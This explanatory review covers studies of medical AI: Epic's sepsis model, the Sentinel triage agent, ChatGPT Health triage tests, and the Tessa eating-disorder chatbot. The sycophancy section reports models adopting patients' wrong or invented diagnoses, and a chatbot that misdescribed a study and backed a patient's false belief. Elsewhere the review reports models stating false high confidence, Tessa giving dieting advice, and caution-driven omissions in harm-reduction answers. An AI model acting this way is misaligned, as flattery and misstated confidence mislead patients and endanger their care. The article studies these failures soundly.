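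Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model had an AUC of 0.63. Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, whose pooled AUC from three independent studies was 0.65.

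Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers objected to defining sepsis by billing codes alone, though he did not consider Epic's analysis wrong. The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises afterwards gives the doctor little new information. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that independent results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, so the same formula was useful in one hospital and worse than chance in another.

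Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can retrain on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. They set each threshold so that the model flagged 60% of the patients who went on to develop sepsis:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
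|---|---|---|
| AUC, lowest and highest of four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Positive predictive value | 7–14% | 13–26% |

All four health systems had retrained the new version, so the study can't separate the effects of local training and the new algorithm. But it shows why copying a threshold from another hospital is risky. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that used Emory's threshold for patients like Michigan's would have missed many more cases.

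Even with the better version, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours. The comparison also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, and they made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

### The Sentinel study

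In March 2026, Kim and colleagues tested an agent called Sentinel, which runs on Claude Opus 4.6 and has 21 tools, 17 of which fetch parts of a patient's record. For every reading, Sentinel looked up the same basic facts, then chose what else to retrieve, such as clinical notes or records of phone calls. It made an average of 14.2 tool calls for readings it graded as emergencies and 8.7 for those it graded "not an issue".

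The 500 readings came from 340 patients in 25 states, all on one weekday. The patients were 70 years old on average, and about a third had heart failure. There were 228 blood-pressure readings, 195 oxygen readings and 77 weights. The agent could use only information available at the time of each reading. It chose one of four grades:

| Grade | Response |
|---|---|
| Emergency | Contact the patient within 60 minutes |
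| Urgent | Contact the patient within 24 hours |
| Monitor | Review within 14 days |
| Not an issue | None |

The six doctors and nurse practitioners graded the same readings without seeing the software's answers. The reference is again the majority grade among the three who saw each reading, which exists for 467 of the 500. The results below count "emergency" and "urgent" together as needing action. The last two rows convert the study's counts to a stream of 1,000 readings, of which about 223 would need action:

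| | Agent | Fixed thresholds | Adaptive baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 88.5% | 98.1% | 18.3% |
| Specificity | 85.7% | 59.2% | 93.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.9% | 40.8% | 46.3% |
| Flags per 1,000 readings | 308 | 535 | 88 |
| Missed cases per 1,000 readings | 26 | 4 | 182 |

The adaptive baseline misses far too many cases to be used alone. Choosing between the agent and the fixed thresholds is harder, because the agent raises 227 fewer flags per 1,000 readings but misses 22 more cases.

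### Is the trade worth it?

On the 467 readings, the agent raised 96 fewer false alarms than the fixed thresholds but missed ten more cases, or about ten fewer false alarms for each extra miss. By the logic of the treatment threshold, the agent is the better choice only if missing a case is less than about ten times as bad as raising a false alarm. If each false alarm takes a nurse five minutes on the phone, ten of them take less than an hour, and overlooking a patient who needed a call that day is surely worse than losing that time.

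Alert fatigue weakens this argument. The thresholds correctly flagged 102 cases and the agent 92. If nurses tired by false alarms overlooked one in ten of the thresholds' correct flags but still acted on all of the agent's, the thresholds would lose their advantage. Hospital staff dismiss so many alerts that a tenth is not a lot. But the study didn't measure how staff would respond to the flags, so nobody knows whether this would happen.

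The agent is also better at telling cases apart, rather than just flagging fewer of them. If a clinic discarded a random tenth of the thresholds' flags, it would keep about 92 correct ones, the same number as the agent, but also about 133 false alarms, compared with the agent's 52. Matching the thresholds' sensitivity by adding random flags to the agent's would mean flagging most of the readings it had cleared. The thresholds are still better for a service that can accept only a handful of misses.

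The rule-based thresholds flagged all 24 emergencies, according to Kim and colleagues' appendix. This contradicts their description of the agent as sensitive to serious readings that rule-based systems "miss entirely". However, the thresholds labelled the emergencies "urgent", along with 226 other readings, because none of the readings scored high enough for the "emergency" label. The agent labelled 56 readings as emergencies, including 23 of the 24. That is an advantage for a nurse deciding whom to phone first, although clinicians disagreed with the label for the other 33. At most one of the 12 cases the agent missed altogether was an emergency.

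The result also depends on which rules the agent is compared with. Some of the study's rules were very easy to trigger. They flagged a systolic pressure above 140, a drop of 20 since the previous reading, and a weekly weight gain of more than 0.91 kg in any patient, with or without heart failure. Nearly half of the patients had hypertension, so a threshold of 140 was bound to produce many flags. A clinic that chose its rules more carefully might get fewer false alarms without missing many more cases, but the study doesn't show how large either change would be.

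Cost is unlikely to settle the choice between the agent and the thresholds. The agent cost $0.34 per reading in language-model fees, or about $1.50 for each flag it avoided compared with the thresholds. This is probably cheaper than the nurse's time, but it excludes development, maintenance and clinical oversight.

### Consistency and disagreement

In the repeat test, the agent gave the same grade all five times for 83 of 100 readings, but it was much more consistent in some categories than in others. Its chance-corrected agreement with itself, where 1 is perfect, was 0.92 for "not an issue" but only 0.62 for "urgent". "Urgent" is one of the two grades that trigger a prompt response, so whether some patients get a call might depend on the run.

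The repeat test used milder readings than the main test. About 10% of the agent's answers were "urgent" or "emergency", compared with 33% in the main test. Most answers in the repeat test were "not an issue", which the agent gives most consistently, so it would probably have been less consistent on the main sample. The difference between the samples also means that the figures per 1,000 readings could be very different for another group of patients.

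The clinicians often disagreed with one another. Pairs of clinicians gave the same reading the same grade 59.7% of the time on average, and all three reviewers agreed on only 42.8% of readings. One reviewer graded 0.8% of readings as emergencies, while another graded 16% that way. The agent matched individual clinicians 62.1% of the time, about as often as they matched one another.

Kim and colleagues compared the agent with each clinician in turn, using the other two reviewers as the reference wherever those two agreed. The agent classified 39 of 40 emergencies as emergencies, compared with 24 of 40 for the clinicians together. It also flagged 90.9% of the cases needing action, compared with 69.5% for the clinicians.

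These figures make the clinicians look more careless than they were. One nurse practitioner called only one of eight emergencies an emergency, but flagged 20 of the 21 cases needing action. This reviewer must therefore have graded at least six of the other seven emergencies "urgent", so most of those patients would still have got a call within a day. The agent flagged 19 of the same 21 cases, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that it outperformed every clinician on both measures. The 40 emergencies also come from at most 24 different readings, because readings reviewed by several clinicians were counted more than once.

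### What the reference can't settle

The study reports its counts unusually openly, but AnsibleHealth tested its own system, paid for the study and supplied the patients. All six clinicians who set the reference are co-authors employed by the company. They didn't see the agent's grades, which reduces the risk of bias, but they may share habits with the people who wrote the agent's instructions. Clinicians elsewhere might distinguish "monitor" from "urgent" differently.

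The reviewers' verdicts are also quick opinions. They had no time limit, but their median time per reading ranged from 7 to 28 seconds, and they worked from a summary that somebody else had assembled. Nobody checked which patients later went to hospital, so if the majority called a reading harmless and the patient was admitted two days later, the study would still count a flag as a false alarm. The results also depend on the choice of reference. The agent's sensitivity fell to 80.0% when Kim and colleagues used the highest grade that any of the three reviewers gave.

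Two physicians later regraded the 17 readings that the agent had graded at least two levels above the majority. Each graded all but one or two higher than the majority had. After discussion, they decided that none of the 17 was a plain false alarm, although they thought the agent had graded six too high. This suggests that the majority was sometimes wrong. But the physicians could see the agent's reasoning, and a fluent argument for escalation may well have persuaded them.

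The study did not give the fixed thresholds' 148 false alarms the same second look, though some of those may also have been justified. The thresholds would also have flagged both of the paper's examples of the agent catching what most clinicians had overlooked. One patient had a blood pressure of 172/117, and the rules flag any diastolic pressure (the lower number) of 110 or more. The other was the 87-year-old woman just out of hospital, whose weight gain was well over the limit of 2 kg in two days. Because the majority of clinicians had graded neither reading urgent, the study counts both of the thresholds' flags as errors.

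The results for the most serious cases are imprecise because there were only 24 emergencies. Detecting 23 of 24 is compatible with a true sensitivity between about 79% and nearly 100%. The uncertainty may be somewhat larger because some patients contributed more than one reading.

The agent may also have hidden limits. Its settings allow 15 rounds of reasoning and 120 seconds per reading, but the time limit evidently did not work as described, because a quarter of the runs in the main test took 131 seconds or more and one of the example cases took 273 seconds. All 1,000 runs finished, but a clinic would need to know what happens to a reading when the agent runs out of time. If the software recorded it as "not an issue", the result could be the same as with an exhausted heart patch.

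### Is there prospective evidence?

No independent group appears to have repeated the Sentinel study, and no one seems to have published results from using the agent on patients' readings as they arrive. It is unclear whether the results would carry over to another company's patients or another language model. Epic's experience is a reason to test whether they do before relying on the agent.

The closest published work covers different tasks. *Conversational AI for remote monitoring in heart failure* (2026) reports a non-randomised controlled pilot in which an AI system phoned 86 heart-failure outpatients every week. The study mainly tested whether the calls were feasible. *Integrating Generative AI into Remote Patient Monitoring* (Rodriguez, Andreadis and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model at NYU Langone Health that summarises home blood-pressure data for clinicians and helps keep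 patients engaged. The researchers have not yet assessed long-term clinical outcomes.

Kim and colleagues plan a prospective study that would compare patients monitored by Sentinel with earlier patients, measuring hospital admissions and deaths instead of opinions. But treatments and staffing change from year to year, and those changes, rather than the agent, might explain most of any difference. Randomly assigning current patients to the agent or to well-chosen thresholds, with the same nurses responding to both, would show much more clearly whether the agent does better.

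## How do language models fail when they judge medical cases?

Sentinel could fetch a patient's records before grading a reading, but a chatbot asked about a symptom by someone at home has only what that person thinks to type. Often no clinician sees the answer before the person acts on it. Researchers usually simulate this situation with vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented patients for whom doctors have already agreed on the right answer. In these tests, models that pass medical licensing exams still tell some patients with emergencies to wait a day or two.

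### Missed emergencies in ChatGPT Health

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for health questions judged how urgently patients needed care. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began the test on 9 January 2026, two days after the product launched, when it ran on gpt-5-mini. They used 30 scenarios, each written as two vignettes. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory values and vital signs. The researchers also varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had offered an opinion. This produced 16 variants of each of the 60 vignettes, or 960 questions, and they asked each one once in a new conversation.

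Three physicians had set the correct level of urgency using clinical guidelines. For half of the vignettes they accepted only one level, and on these ChatGPT Health did worst at the two ends of the scale:

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

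The emergencies came from only two illnesses, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The asthma patient was a 36-year-old man who was still wheezing after using his inhaler four times, and 28 of 32 responses told him to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. For diabetic ketoacidosis, 5 of 32 responses gave the same advice. In a separate check on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health missed no emergencies in 128 responses.

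The model's explanations suggest what went wrong with the asthma case. One response described the man's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that he wasn't breathing well enough, then played it down because he could still speak in full sentences. A stroke matches a familiar description from the start, but this man's case is an emergency because his condition is likely to worsen. The 72-year-old with heart failure is similar, since much of the concern about his weight is how it is changing.

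Extra data didn't reliably improve the advice. All five ketoacidosis errors occurred when the message included laboratory results, and the responses described some of those results as reassuring. For patients who could safely stay at home, the same kind of data cut the share of overly urgent advice from 95.3% to 34.4%.

The most worrying result is that ChatGPT Health often failed to show a banner with a suicide helpline number, a safeguard that should be simple. The banner appeared for only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. For a 27-year-old who described suicidal thoughts and a possible method, it appeared in all 16 responses when his message contained only symptoms, but in none when the message also contained normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on his risk.

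According to Healthcare Brew (2026), OpenAI said the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, replied that people will use it that way anyway. OpenAI also promoted the product as helping users judge how urgently to see a clinician, so testing its triage seems fair.

### How much of the result comes from the test?

The Mount Sinai prompt made the chatbot choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes the hedged advice an ordinary conversation might produce. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, checked how much the format matters. They ran one variant of each vignette twice through six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, first with the original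 prompt and then with messages rewritten to sound like a patient. The table shows how many of the 12 answers sent each emergency patient straight to the emergency department:

| Vignette | Original prompt | Patient's wording, one-letter answer | Patient's wording, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with data | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 12 | 3 or 6 |
| Asthma, with data | 12 | 12 | 7 or 8 |
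| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Two cells have two figures because two language models sorted the free answers into levels, and their results sometimes differed. The overall share of missed emergencies was 17% with the original prompt, 21% with one-letter answers to the patient's wording and 50% with free answers.

In the free answers that count as misses for ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the advice was typically to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the values were high or the patient couldn't check them. The scale has no level for "today", so the graders recorded "within 24–48 hours", although none of the free answers that count as misses advised waiting two days. A physician on the research team reviewed 23 free answers, chosen to include many difficult ones, and considered 20 safe. The same physician didn't accept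 that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department, and most of the original study's misses came from that case.

The critique also has limitations. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the underlying models rather than ChatGPT Health, and used only one of the 16 variants. An earlier version of their paper argued that free-text answers fix the triage errors, because in their own asthma scenario GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 25 of 25 free-text answers but only 4 of 25 one-letter answers. They had to correct that claim, since free-text answers scored slightly worse overall with the original vignettes.

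The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in ordinary use, but it is more relevant to software that sorts patients into queues. A monitoring programme needs one grade per reading, so it forces a model's answer into a category, much as the Mount Sinai prompt did. If that category omits the model's advice to come in today, the patient may wait two days.

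### A threshold that nobody wrote down

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite pattern to the Mount Sinai study. It tested 15 general-purpose models on 112 psychiatric vignettes at four levels of urgency. The models rated only 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) too low, each time by one level. Of their 786 errors, 763 rated the case too urgent. They did worst on patients who needed an assessment within a week, with 19.6% correct, and four models got none of those 28 cases right, whereas the Mount Sinai study had found the middle of the scale easiest.

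This is partly because ranking cases by urgency is a different skill from deciding where one level ends and the next begins. The 15 models ranked the cases similarly but put the boundaries in different places. Weilnhammer and colleagues worked out a correction for each model, such as moving some of its grades down a level, then applied it to the model's grades for newly worded messages about the same patients. Accuracy improved, and the models missed no more emergencies than before.

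So a language model that grades urgency has thresholds, like a fixed rule, but they come from training and nobody can look them up. There's no reason to expect a general chatbot's thresholds to match the treatment thresholds that suit a particular clinic. A clinic could add a written correction on top of the model, but the study doesn't show that a correction would work for new patients. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells its own health assistant.

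In this study the models reported high confidence in 95.6% of their answers, including all 23 missed emergencies. A common proposal is to let a model handle the cases it is sure about and send the rest to a clinician, but this works only if the model reports lower confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Here it would have caught none of the missed emergencies. A model generates the words "high confidence" in the same way as the rest of its answer, so they can't be relied on as a measure of accuracy unless someone has compared them with actual error rates.

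### The Oxford study: models alone and with people

Researchers wrote the messages in all of these tests, but in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues had members of the public write them. Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave them medical situations to act out, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Each participant had to name the conditions they had considered and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

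The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
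| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using a model, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

The transcripts show that the models' advantage disappeared in their conversations with users. A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, well below what the models achieved with the full scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opening messages left out information needed for the right answer, and only seven of those users supplied more later. Participants then failed to pick out the correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, a third of them correct, and the participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate.

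The models also made plain mistakes. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended both a partial American phone number and Australia's emergency number.

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, more often than real people did, but their scores barely predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. The models' scores on exam questions about the same conditions were no better at predicting this, since some models scored above 80% on topics where fewer than 20% of their users got the scenario right.

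The study's participants worked from a script and weren't ill or frightened. People describing their own symptoms may leave out different things. All three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether people using them would do better. The result shows only that these chatbots didn't help people choose better actions, not that chatbots lead people to choose worse ones.

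### Wording and the patient's opinion

The way a patient describes a case can change a language model's answer, even when the facts are complete. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) compares medical exam cases written in clinical prose with the same cases told in a patient's voice. Accuracy fell by about ten percentage points across 12 open models with the patient's version, with no sign of a smaller drop in larger models. When software restated the patient's account as a clinical summary before the model answered, about half of the lost accuracy returned, so much of the problem seems to lie in the style rather than the content. But the two kinds of text were also generated with different settings, which may explain some of the gap. The largest model tested had only 24 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading commercial models have.

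Other people's opinions can also change a model's advice. In the Mount Sinai study, the advice changed in 13.3% of borderline cases that included a remark such as "my friend said it's nothing serious", compared with 3.3% of those without one. Nearly all of the altered advice was still clinically acceptable. In cases with one clear answer, such remarks had no significant effect.

The patient's own opinion seems to influence language models more strongly. They tend to agree with their users, a habit known as sycophancy, partly because developers train them to give answers that people rate highly. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) measured this in nine models with 1,391 diagnostic cases. A simulated patient described the symptoms, and the model listed its five most likely diagnoses. The patient then insisted three times on a wrong diagnosis without adding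 any medical facts.

On average, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis as their leading one in 23.2% of conversations. The rate was 43.0% when the patient claimed to have a rare condition that doctors had dismissed for years. It also depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Adopted a wrong but similar disease | Adopted an invented disease |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.7% | 2.8% |
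| Average of all nine models | 32.1% | Not reported here |
| Gemma-3-27B | Not reported here | 50.0% |

Adopting the patient's diagnosis was always an error, because the researchers had chosen a wrong one. A patient who disagreed without naming any disease gave the model no new medical reason to reconsider, yet caused it to change its leading diagnosis more often than most patients who named one. That isn't necessarily bad, since even strong models get half of the hardest cases wrong and a second look might help.

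None of this affects a weight threshold. The rule flags a 2 kg gain even if the 72-year-old is convinced that it came from his daughter's cooking. A system like VitalDiagnosis interviews the patient before grading his risk, so his explanation could lead it to withdraw a correct alert. It would be sensible to let his answers raise an alert's urgency automatically but have a nurse approve any reduction.

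### Omitted and invented facts

The most dangerous errors in a language model's medical advice may be omissions, which doctors can miss because they tend to check what an answer contains. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) built a benchmark from 100 clinical cases and 1,000 variants of them, and 29 physicians judged which actions would help or harm the patient. According to *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026), the advice of the 24 systems tested could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. An answer can be fluent and seem complete even when it leaves out a crucial test, so nothing in the text prompts the reader to look for it.

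Some omissions may come from caution. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm an answer could do by leaving something out, on a scale from 0 to 4. On four of its scenarios about harm reduction (making a risky behaviour less dangerous when the person won't stop), GPT-5.2 scored 2 or more while Anthropic's Opus scored 1 or less. Many of the benchmark's scores come from a single answer, so the size of these gaps is uncertain. Still, training a model to avoid risky subjects may put patients who need the information at risk.

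Language models invent names because they generate probable continuations of the text, and a made-up name can fit the pattern of a real one. Gemma accepted invented diseases in half of its conversations because a patient asserted them, and MedGemma, its medically trained counterpart, did so in 26.2%. These figures measure how readily models accept an invention, not how often they produce one unprompted. Manoranjan and colleagues also recount the case of an elderly man with leukaemia whose chatbot wrongly supported his belief that he had a rare complication. The chatbot misdescribed a study, and two of the study's authors contradicted the chatbot, but he refused treatment until it was too late.

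### Why the same question can get different answers

A model's answers vary from run to run partly because it draws at random between probable words. But they can still vary when an operator turns off the random draw by setting a control called the temperature to zero.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A language model does enormous numbers of these additions.

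A server usually processes several users' questions together, in a batch, to save time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) explains that the size of the batch affects how the chips divide up the sums, and so the order of the additions. This changes the results very slightly. If two words are almost equally probable, the change can affect which one the model chooses, and every later word depends on that choice. The model's answer about a patient can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

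Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, but in a borderline triage case the same kind of variation might change the answer from "urgent" to "monitor".

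The number and type of chips also affect a model's output, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The effect is largest in reasoning models because they write out long intermediate steps before answering, which gives a small early difference more text in which to grow.

The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With that change, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the best version of the fix took 42 seconds and the ordinary software took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the method into SGLang, a program for running language models. A company that runs its own model can therefore get reproducible output if it also keeps the model, instructions, software and hardware the same. A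 company that rents a model over the internet depends on what the provider offers. An agent such as Sentinel also needs a stored copy of the records it fetched, because the patient's chart may have changed by the time an auditor reruns the case.

Reproducible answers would help an auditor but do little for the patient. Weilnhammer and colleagues sent the same messages to their chatbots three times and got almost the same grades each time, but only about 53% of the grades were right. Determinism also doesn't make a model consistent across similar messages. The two Oxford participants who got opposite advice about a brain bleed had typed slightly different words, and a fully deterministic model could also have given them opposite advice.

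### When models do better than doctors

Some studies find that models outperform physicians. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2024), which Bean and colleagues cite, found that models working alone solved diagnostic problems better than doctors did, even doctors who had a model's help. Sentinel also flagged more of the cases needing prompt action than its individual clinician reviewers did.

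These findings are compatible with the failures because the tasks differ. In a diagnostic problem, somebody has already examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and written them down. The Oxford scenarios show how much that helps. They also show that models are better at naming a disease than at deciding what to do about it. Given the complete scenarios, the same three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases but chose the right action in only 56.3%. Success on diagnostic problems is therefore weak evidence that a model can run a triage queue.

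The choice of cases also affects accuracy scores. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89.11% accuracy for six models, but 25 of its 50 vignettes described patients who needed immediate emergency care, so software that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50%.

It is also unclear how well doctors would have done in the Mount Sinai test. Its three physicians set the answers using guidelines, and no other doctors took the test for comparison. The physician working with Fraile Navarro and colleagues independently reviewed 15 disputed answers and gave a view within the official range for only six. In the psychiatric study, two clinicians rating the same vignette agreed 63.1% of the time. A model that misses the official answer half the time may be dangerous, or it may be about as good as a typical doctor, and we can't tell which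 without testing doctors on the same cases.

### Have newer models fixed the problems?

Newer models don't always recognise more emergencies than older ones. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer models from the same four families. The share of emergencies recognised rose by 7.1 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and 4.2 for Grok, didn't change for GPT-5, and fell by 3.6 for Gemini Pro. They also report that OpenEvidence, a medical AI product, missed 12.5% of the emergencies in the Mount Sinai vignettes. It missed a quarter of those described by symptoms alone and none of those with objective data.

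A more recent test used questions about breathing problems. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that advice was not urgent enough in 8% of high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 16% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% from Grok 4.1. Each model gave only 50 such responses, so the ranking is uncertain.

The retests of the Mount Sinai vignettes used other products and models, so they don't show whether ChatGPT Health has improved or whether its crisis banner now works. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna defer less than most of the open models, though Luna still changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations when the patient insisted on a similar disease. The Oxford finding is still based on models from 2024. Retesting it would require recruiting people again, because simulated patients didn't behave like the real ones.

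## Why are language models used as coaches, and does it work?

Companies offer language models to the public as coaches mainly because mistakes in coaching tend to do less harm than mistakes in medical decisions. Coaches explain, encourage and give lifestyle advice, but do not diagnose, prescribe or change treatment. A chatbot that tells a man with severe asthma to wait until tomorrow to see a doctor can seriously harm him, while one that tells him to walk before lunch when after lunch would have been better does little harm. Language models are also well suited to conversation, users can ignore advice they don't like, and American law regulates wellness products much less strictly than medical devices.

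These reasons are fairly strong for healthy adults who want to sleep better or exercise more. They are much weaker for people who are pregnant or who have an eating disorder, diabetes or suicidal thoughts, and a coach often lacks the information to identify them.

### What a conversation adds

Older coaching chatbots matched each message to one of a fixed set of intentions and replied with a template. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes this approach as rigid and too general. The chatbots could personalise advice using numbers such as step counts, but little else. A language model can also use what people tell it, for example that they hate gyms or look after a grandchild on Tuesdays.

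In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2025) built an exercise app around this ability. Its coach, Beebo, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and asks new users about their motives, past attempts and obstacles, then proposes a plan for the week. For each reply, one prompt makes the model choose a strategy from motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out people's own reasons for changing instead of telling them what to do. A second makes it write the reply using that strategy.

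Variation in a language model's output is also acceptable in coaching, because two different exercise plans can both be sensible. An urgent reading, however, should get the same grade every time.

The chatbot MoveMentor is a compromise between templates and free generation. It uses a language model to write questions and answers in advance, then retrieves an answer that fits what the user asked. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* criticises this for using too little of the model's ability, but this approach allows someone to read every answer before a user sees it.

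### When ordinary advice is harmful

In the terms of the treatment threshold, the harm H of telling someone to go to bed half an hour earlier is close to zero. But H depends on who gets the advice:

| User | Ordinary coaching advice | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Has an eating disorder | "Eat 500 calories a day less than you burn" | The target feeds the illness |
| Is pregnant | "Here's a plan to lose the weight you gained this month" | Dieting may deprive mother and baby of nutrients |
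| Takes insulin for diabetes | "Go for a run before dinner" | Exercise can push glucose dangerously low |
| Has suicidal thoughts | "Put your phone away an hour before bed" | Nobody asks why she isn't sleeping |

A reviewer who saw only the advice would probably approve all four sentences. The coach can't detect the problem without information about the user's condition, which people don't always mention or know about. A woman may be pregnant for several weeks before she knows it.

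Users can decline a coach's advice, but this protects them only if they can tell that the advice is bad. Someone with an eating disorder, for example, may be eager to follow a calorie target. Good coaches are also designed to be persuasive, and the better they are at motivating people, the less their makers can count on users to ignore their mistakes. People with access to Beebo spent more than five times as long in the app as people without it, and Jörke and colleagues discuss the risk that users become attached to such a coach or rely on it too much.

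A small error can also harm many people when they all use the same system. A human coach who handles eating disorders badly can harm only their own clients. If an automated coach has a million users and 1% of them have an eating disorder, those 10,000 people could all get the same badly judged reply.

The wellness category does nothing about any of this, since no regulator needs to have checked a calorie target.

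### Tessa

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, was closing its helpline and promoting a chatbot called Tessa. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023) describes what happened. Researchers had built Tessa with NEDA's money to help prevent eating disorders, and gave it only prewritten replies because they thought AI wasn't ready for these users. But in 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a feature that could generate new answers.

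In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked the NEDA chatbot Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Its answer included resources on "healthy eating habits". When she asked for more detail, it told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week, and that she should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000. She sent screenshots to NEDA, which took Tessa down within 24 hours.

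NEDA also blamed "bad actors" for tricking the chatbot, according to AI Incident Database's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* (2023), but Maxwell's opening question was one a worried user might ask. Cass's founder said that NEDA's contract covered the new feature, but NEDA's chief executive said that nobody had told the charity about it and that she would not have approved it. Either way, the researchers had tested a chatbot that could give only prewritten replies, so their results no longer applied to the one people were using.

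Tessa's prewritten text may have been at fault too. In October 2022 the head of another eating-disorder charity complained that Tessa had told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks such as chips with fruit. Cass says this advice came from the script, but the psychologist who helped lead the original team denies that the team wrote it. If Cass is right, scripted advice could still be unsafe, but it was easy to correct because somebody could find the passage and delete it. Cass says it also promptly dealt with a bad answer from the generative feature in early 2023, yet Maxwell got another within months.

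### How a coach analyses wearable data

Coaches that use data from wearables need to get numbers right as well as words. *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google built one such coach, Fitbit Insights explorer, which it offered to some American Fitbit users from October 2024 to February 2025.

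Suppose a user asks, "Did I sleep longer last month on days when I walked more?" A language model first identifies the relevant measurements (sleep and steps), the dates and the calculation needed. The software restricts this output to a list of permitted values, so the model can't select a measurement that doesn't exist. Ordinary code then does the calculation. Another component retrieves background information, such as a term's meaning or the typical range for adults. Finally, a language model turns the results into an explanation.

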